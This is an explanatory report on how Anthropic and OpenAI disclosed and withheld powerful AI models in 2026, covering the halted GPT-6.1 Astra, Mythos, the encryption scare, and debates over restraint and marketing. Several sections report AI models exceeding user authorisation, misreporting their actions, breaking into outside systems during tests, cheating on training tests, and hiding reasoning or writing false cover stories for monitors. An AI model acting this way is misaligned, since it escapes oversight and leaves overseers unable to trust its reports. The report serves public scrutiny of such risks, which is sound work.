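The next day the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects expert comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The experts quoted approved of the decision but did not think a company's word was enough. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" and asked for independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He also warned against simply training the model until it passed the tests it had failed, since it might still misbehave in other situations.

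Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports withholding the model, but regulators and independent laboratories can test brakes, whereas the public information, as Baronchelli pointed out, did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also worried about groups of agents, whose behaviour researchers cannot always predict by testing each agent alone.

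Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was the least impressed. He called the decision "one small step on a much larger journey", and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see. He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. The centre had asked Barez whether he welcomed the move, a question that invites approval, and a handful of comments cannot show what researchers as a whole thought. Still, these were specialists, and none of those quoted here dismissed OpenAI's costly decision as publicity.

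### What the developers disclosed

The table covers what Anthropic and OpenAI published in their launch and safety posts, and for GPT-6.1 Astra what the first reports contained.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger claimed | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Exceeds what the user authorised and may misreport what it did |
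| Evidence shown | Detailed accounts of patched flaws, test scores, hashes of unpatched flaws | Test scores, and short descriptions of attacks on an unnamed browser and operating system | None |
| Figures missing | How many of the thousands of flaws people had confirmed as severe | How many hardened systems it broke into, and how much experts helped | How often it failed, and how much harm could follow |
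| Outside testers named | Partner companies that had used the model, but no independent tester | None, though OpenAI referred to outside testing | None |
| Stated benefits | Defenders repair flaws before attackers find them | The same, along with better general performance | None |
| Who gets access | Eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations | The public in stages, with the advanced cyber functions for approved users | No public release |
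| What would end the restriction | Safeguards that block dangerous outputs, with no date or required score | Better-adjusted safeguards and wider approved access, with no date or required score | Not stated |

Anthropic showed the most evidence for Mythos, though it had the smallest group of users to persuade. But it also needed to convince software makers to act on reports about their own programs, and detailed evidence helps with that. OpenAI was about to sell Astra to the public, so it had more reason to describe the safeguards, which took up much of its post on 1 September. It had little commercial reason to publish its test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't selling the model and outsiders had nothing to patch. Other developers could still have learned from the results, since their own agents may have the same faults.

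Neither company said what test a model would have to pass before its restriction ended. Without such a test, outsiders cannot tell whether a model stays restricted because it is still dangerous or because the restriction has become commercially useful. They also cannot tell whether a later release is due to better safeguards or a competitor's launch.

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first when it launched the model on 30 September, but Business Today's headline presented Argon as a model for longer work tasks. Developers sometimes limit access to new models because they are short of computing power or want feedback from a few customers first, and Google may have done so for one of these reasons.

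### Anthropic's encryption papers, 30 November

On the night of 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Many people came to believe in late November that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects banks and websites, but Anthropic's findings were much narrower.

Much of the internet's security relies on RSA and similar methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but organisations have begun moving to replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are American standards based on lattices, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking the standards would mean solving problems about these grids that mathematicians thought too hard even for a quantum computer. The standards use structured lattices,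 whose extra regularity makes them efficient but might also help an attacker.

Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier one, but only when the problems are enormous. Suppose, for example, that an old method takes 2^*n* steps to solve a problem of size *n* and a new one takes *n*^100. At size 100, the old method takes about 10^30 steps and the new one takes 10^200. The new method becomes faster only when *n* reaches about 1,000. Anthropic's method is likewise much slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use, and those attacks are already impractical.

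An independent panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not break the smallest versions of the standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the same figure as a number of quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and said the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The attack is impossible for now whether the figure refers to operations or quantum bits.

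#### Five days of rumours

Anthropic sent its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Ten days later, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (2026), Nature ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. On 27 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that a major theoretical result was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use, but the rumours continued.

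On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that he then explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. But the site listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, and people speculated. When someone on X claimed that an AI laboratory had cracked a widely used form of RSA, Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people".

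Musk's reply appears in Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026), published on 30 November. Three unnamed people told Reuters about the plan but said much depended on whether the flaw was merely theoretical. Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. By then two members of Congress were asking for a classified briefing. NPR, which discloses that Anthropic gives it money, reached three researchers who had reviewed the work. It reported before publication that the attack was impractical.

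Anthropic published the papers that night and stated that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. It had tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat. It still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods available, though the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

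#### Who was responsible for the scare

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, blamed Anthropic. On Monday he had posted that major cryptocurrencies were safe, and the next day he asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to calm people. His remarks appear in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Before the papers came out, Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, told CNN that the whole affair was a circus, and he criticised both governments and AI companies for letting the rumours spread without comment, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*. Knodel wished everyone had waited for the papers instead of speculating.

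Anthropic did not start the false claim about RSA, and it had good reason to let experts check the work privately. But it could have announced on Sunday that its findings did not threaten any system in use, as Aaronson had already written on Friday without revealing the method. Perhaps Anthropic wanted the reviewers to finish first. An official denial might also have drawn attention to the research, but by Sunday it already had the world's attention. Secrecy protects users while a software maker writes a patch, but these findings didn't require one.

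Anthropic had left less room for speculation when it announced a similar discovery in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption method. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. When it published, it also notified the American standards agency's public mailing list and stated near the top of its post that no production system was affected. The public therefore learned of the attacks and their limits together, whereas in November people waited days to find out what the news was.

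#### A nothingburger, or a milestone

Mert Mumtaz, head of the cryptocurrency infrastructure firm Helius, called Anthropic's cryptography research "a complete NOTHINGBURGER" before the company published it, and said afterwards that it was even less than he had expected. Pearl (2026) also used the word in the headline *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way*, and described the weekend's rumours as "downright apocalyptic". NPR's headline used the verb "crack", which is accurate only if qualified as "theoretical".

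Some of the public reaction was angrier. ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת* collected replies to Anthropic's post on X. One user accused the company of frightening the world for days to promote regulation that would limit its competitors, and another complained that security teams had lost days to panic. These replies came from people annoyed enough to post, and they can't establish Anthropic's motives. But the timing invited suspicion, because on the same day chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay asking for government power to halt the development of dangerous models, and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next one. The company had gone public two weeks earlier, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes, and its shares rose more than 10% that Monday. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise can't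 be attributed to the encryption rumours or the essay alone.

Cryptographers took the papers more seriously than the word "nothingburger" suggests. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that there was no cause for panic, and that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption because it earns trust by surviving such attacks. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point called the result "a genuine scientific milestone" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The review group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether it would ever become practical. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, called the resources the attack needs "galactic" but added that such large requirements have tended to shrink.

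Part of the work can be checked unusually well because Anthropic published versions of its main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Knodel points out that a verified proof can still leave doubt about what the result means for security. In The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they concern do not exist.

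The scare might also have led organisations to delay moving to the new standards. The review group advised against delay because it would leave them using older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that can quickly replace one method with another. On 2 December Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies issued a joint statement urging organisations to switch as soon as possible, according to CNA's *Anthropic, others support US post-quantum encryption guidance*.

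## The case for warning the public and holding the model back

Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it so that defenders could start work before attackers had an equally capable model. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that securing the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially "over just the next few months". The argument is that other developers will soon have the same capability, that defenders need time to repair their systems, and that most of them will act only if someone tells them. A public statement may also bind the company that makes it and inform legislators. Each of these claims depends on a premise that could be false.

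### Time to repair

Anthropic was right that others would soon catch up. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. But OpenAI also limited access to its model's most advanced cyber functions. The more important date for defenders is when someone gets such a model without any restrictions, perhaps because a developer publishes an open-weight version or a thief copies the parameters. Anthropic said only that this would happen before long. The argument holds only if that day is close enough to make repairs urgent but far enough away for defenders to finish a good share of them.

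The repairs also have to make attacks harder. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a video in which Anthropic's researchers gave the example of chaining together five flaws in one program. Repairing just one of the flaws may break such a chain, so defenders could become safer without finding every flaw.

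Patches can also help attackers. Once a software maker publishes one, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and machines without the patch are exposed. Mythos could write exploits for such flaws on its own. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) says this will force organisations to change how they schedule patches. According to daily.dev's summary of its technical account, Anthropic accepted that attackers might have the advantage for a while but expected defenders to benefit more in the long run. A head start for defenders could shorten the time that attackers have the advantage.

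Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June, roughly 50 partners with early access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. This supports the claim that defenders could use the model, but Anthropic counted the flaws they found, not the ones that were fixed.

### Why tell everyone

A private warning to Anthropic's partners would have missed most of the people who needed to act, because a patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it, and most owners were not partners. Some of the advice that followed the public announcement was useful to people without Mythos. Anthropic's researchers recommended using AI models already on the market to look for flaws and badly configured cloud systems. Help Net Security reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested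 Mythos, recommended regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not for sale. Still, a public warning helps only if people act on it, and the advice to install updates was not new.

OpenAI went further in August by disclosing an assessment it had not finished, citing transparency. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it had similarly described the safeguards it was preparing. Early disclosure gives outsiders more time to prepare, but some warnings will be false alarms. The policy therefore makes sense only if a false alarm does less damage than a late warning.

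OpenAI did not endorse withholding a model for long. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, quotes a post that day by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman did not think it "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", and he hoped OpenAI would need only a little longer. Anthropic also hoped to eventually offer Mythos-class models widely.

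### Promises made in public

A public statement binds a developer only if the developer loses something by breaking it. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Keeping that promise was expensive. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing power as running them.

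Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Because the pledge had been public, journalists could still bring up its withdrawal six months later, but that is a fairly weak constraint. Anthropic's reasoning is compatible with withholding Mythos, since a company can keep a model off the market while developing the next one, but it is harder to reconcile with a halt to training.

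A public warning gives Congress and voters information they need to decide whether new rules are necessary. A developer can tell the White House about a dangerous model privately, but that does not inform Congress or the public. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. At the time, the administration was working out how to evaluate models before release.

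### Why silence may be worse

A developer that says nothing may still have to explain why its product is late. Earlier in the week of the Astra warning, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing down its testing. The warning also followed a Reuters exclusive about more agents escaping containment, according to the agency's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI may have spoken partly because reporters were getting close to the story. But if it had delayed Astra without explanation, people might well have linked the model to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. Leaks and rumours can also spread when a developer stays silent, as Anthropic found with the draft about Mythos in March and the encryption scare in November.

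A company would probably suffer more damage if outsiders discovered later that it had known about a danger and kept quiet. However, a company that speaks quickly may get things wrong, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. To publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records, and the search missed some relevant ones. Anthropic found these in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and discovered from them a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

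Anthropic's first account was therefore incomplete. But if the company had waited for the full search, it would have known about three break-ins for weeks without telling the public, and a leak during that time could have looked like evidence of a cover-up.

### A model that stays inside the company

Holding a model back from customers does not make it safe if the company still uses it. This objection is awkward for people who favour restraint because both companies accept it. On 1 September, OpenAI distinguished between malicious people using Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions, and said the second was a danger in internal development as well as after release.

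Internal models may have fewer protections than released ones. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of its released products, which is standard for security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in similar circumstances, and one of the models was unreleased, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

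Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every internal run in which a model used tools. Now, if its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Such rules matter at least as much as the decision not to sell, because staff may use a model heavily for months before any customer sees it.

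### The Axios report of 24 November

In late November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

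Her sources described two technical problems. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, and some get around safety measures to do it. Developers also monitor models' written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden it or written a false "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

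Mills offered no independent measurements, such as failure rates or test results, so readers could not tell whether the models deceived their monitors often or only in a few unusual tests. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they may be a small share of the staff, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

Some published evidence supports this view. OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said two days before the Axios report that he expected current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

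In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. This partly answers the charge about profits, but Anthropic did not say what would make it stop.

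Two Democratic legislators called for action in response. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted his party to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports both remarks and quotes the activist Melanie D'Arrigo telling the companies to "Pull the plug". The Tennessee Holler, a progressive news site, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models too dangerous to release.

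These reactions support the claim that warnings reach legislators. But the warning came from anonymous employees, and Casar asked to hear from them, not from their employers. Legislators may give less weight to a company's own announcement if they suspect that it leaves out what most worries the staff.

### Internal use, narrow products or no stronger models

People who favour restraint disagree about what should happen to such models. Some would have companies keep the strongest ones for internal use. Customers could not misuse them, and the companies could still use them for research, including on defence. But the companies would still have to control the models, and they alone would decide who benefited. Altman's objection to keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" applies too.

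The companies could instead sell narrow products for business, science or mathematics without offering the model's full capabilities, an option described in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Both companies have already published results from models they have not released. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked on with an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Readers can use a proof without access to the model. A product that takes customers' instructions is harder to confine, since hacking skill is hard to separate from general ability. The company would also still run the full model internally.

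Some of the people who spoke to Mills wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. That would avoid the problem of controlling stronger models, but if only one company stopped, its rivals could still build them. In September, Amodei called only for a slower pace and said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as Freedom Bunker quotes him. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, agreed with him and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

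Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that several developers agree not to go beyond a set level of capability until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

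A limit of this kind could apply during training, before a company had a more dangerous model to use internally. But developers would have to choose the score without knowing which abilities would appear near it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thanked the company in a reply and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

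One example Pachocki gave of a milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. But he did not specify exactly what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out, citing Reuters. Without an outside verifier, each company would decide for itself when it was safe to continue.

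## The case that the warnings are marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI make money from the models they warn people about, so many people suspect that the warnings are a kind of advertising. Some critics think the developers exaggerate what their models can do. Others accept that the danger is real but think the developers use it to sell their products, or to win regulations that would burden their competitors. These charges need different evidence, and a company could be guilty of one but not the others.

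### Exaggerated capabilities

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was among the first to question Anthropic's claims about Mythos. On 8 April, NBC News reported her view that Anthropic had left out many details that outsiders would need to verify its claims. Four days later, the Observer reported her complaint that the company had given no comparison with existing security tools, "nor any false-positive rates".

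A tool that flagged every line of a program would catch every flaw in it and be useless, so a count of real flaws means little without a count of false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's contractors mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings, but another copy of the model had already filtered the reports they checked, so their agreement doesn't show how many false positives the model produced before filtering.

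Anthropic also gave little evidence comparing Mythos with older tools. Its best example was the FFmpeg flaw that automated tools had missed, but one example can't show how many flaws those tools would have found for the same money, or how many they would have found that Mythos missed.

Other sceptics had less evidence. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but admitted he had not been able to try it. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his fellow professors considered Mythos "pretty much more of the same".

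The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, and its results show that Anthropic didn't make up the capability. Mythos succeeded in expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, and no model could complete those tasks before April 2025. However, the systems it attacked had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, compared this to scoring a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper. The test therefore didn't show how Mythos would do against a well-defended company, and it didn't provide the false-positive rates that Khlaaf wanted.

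In November, according to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and recommended assessing risk with the established methods that engineers use in other fields.

### Real dangers used to sell

An accurate description of a danger can also be advertising. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, called the announcement "FOMO marketing at its finest", meaning that it played on people's fear of missing out. His theory is that a model customers can't have makes them curious about the Claude models they can buy. He left open whether Mythos was mostly a breakthrough or mostly theatre, and his theory could be true either way.

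Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". He added that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have a rational incentive to stress the worst case, even if they privately expect much less. Martin observed that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Many of the people who heard Anthropic's warning therefore had their own reasons to spread it.

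The documents read partly like advertisements. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos introduces the company's "most capable frontier model to date" and reports a "striking leap" in its scores. But Anthropic could hardly have avoided this, since the model's capabilities made it dangerous. Researchers took OpenAI's earlier warning about GPT-2 as a boast for the same reason.

Amodei gave a partial answer in August, quoted in Willison (2026). He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but blamed "a crisis of trust" going back decades and doubted that a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive message would help. If the warnings are advertising, they don't seem to have improved the public's view of AI. But banks and software companies, which spend far more, may react differently. A section of Fortune's profile of Amodei, headed "Safety leads to sales", notes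 that businesses also care about whether a model follows instructions and why it gives the answers it does. A company can profit from a reputation for caution, but repeated false warnings would damage that reputation.

#### Criti-hype

Critics can advertise a product without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about the power of its technology and then warns about the consequences. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw describes coming to the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta has a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things. Meta would like investors to believe that its advertising is that effective, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating its sales pitch.

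The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe. The idea also fits some of the reaction to Mythos. A columnist who wrote, without ever having used the model, that it could bring down the banking system was spreading Anthropic's account of its own product, even if the column also attacked the company.

Vinsel's idea is useful as advice to check what a technology can do before arguing about its effects, and Khlaaf did that by asking questions. But the idea isn't evidence that a particular claim is false. If Mythos can do what Anthropic says it can, a critic who repeats the claim is right, even though Anthropic profits from the publicity.

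### Rules that would burden rivals

David Sacks advises President Trump on technology and was his AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until May. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when Amodei urged developers to slow down in September, Sacks called it a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write or apply rules in the industry's interest. Sacks thought that a company worried about its own work could stop without anyone's permission. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted liability for harmful products to keep developers in check, instead of having officials approve each model.

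Sacks is right that a developer can slow down without a new law. But a developer might sincerely want to slow down only if its competitors do too, because otherwise it would lose business while the danger remained. Such a company would ask for a rule that binds everyone. A company hoping to hold back its rivals would ask for the same thing, so the request alone isn't enough to determine a developer's motive.

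Sacks was less convincing when he suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a public warning, had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Coxon's later conduct makes it less likely that Anthropic arranged his departure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he was at a protest outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

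Sacks has interests of his own. CBS News notes that he is a venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, and both companies now compete with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic has revenue at stake too, but a financial interest doesn't refute his argument or its warnings.

Anthropic's proposals count against the simplest version of the charge, that it wants to burden small competitors with paperwork. Its framework of June 2026 would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic is well above those limits. Amodei made a similar point in an earlier dispute with Sacks over "fear-mongering". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he replied that Anthropic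 had not supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, until the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories.

Open-weight models are a more plausible target, because they offer customers a cheaper alternative to Claude. In July, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he called less capable open models "a public good". But he wanted tighter controls on what goes into powerful ones, including advanced chips bound for authoritarian governments. Those controls could well help Anthropic's business, but they also follow from its stated belief that nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model, so supporting them is weak evidence about its motives.

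#### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It gave outsiders an unusual look at what the company asks for in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, sets out the main terms:

- The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
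- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

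The angriest response came from people who want AI regulated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Critics found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic's policy team had chosen to put the company's "business interests" ahead of safety.

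Sacks suspects Anthropic of using fear to get strict rules, while the safety advocates accused it of asking for lax ones. The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, because OpenAI and Google would also benefit from a high bar for blocking models and from fewer state laws. It is better evidence that Anthropic's own convenience affects its proposals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* points out that the company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The critics did not think this draft was strong.

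Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other laboratories had. Bullock offered a kinder explanation as well, which was that a person who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had reason to distrust the Trump administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

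Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft bill's damage thresholds came from California law, and that the bill would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said the draft did not include everything the company wants passed. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement, but replied that a company's opening request anchors the negotiation and that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds. Cimino's answer shows that Anthropic responds to pressure from its allies, but the company learned what they thought of the draft only through a leak.

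### What the companies gained and gave up

Anthropic has done well since it announced Mythos. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public for about $81 billion and raised another $26 billion privately. At the offer price, the seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity.

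The timing looks suspicious at first because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it announced Mythos. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up 47% on the second. These figures imply about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second.

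But Mythos was not on general sale. Anthropic's growth came mainly from demand for the Claude models that people could buy, particularly Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The announcement may have sent some customers to those products, as Trent suspected, but the published totals don't separate them from customers who would have come anyway. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September, and such large buyers presumably try a product before committing. Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 in June, so the growth since then would include the effect of a new product as well as any effect of the Mythos publicity.

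OpenAI's figures have the same problem. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports, from a single source, that OpenAI told investors growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, bringing annualised revenue to $50 billion. Customers could buy Astra, so they may have wanted the model regardless of the warning. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models.

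Talk of danger did not keep Anthropic's valuation up either. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and again in November after technology shares fell. The final price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue those that don't.

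#### The price of holding back

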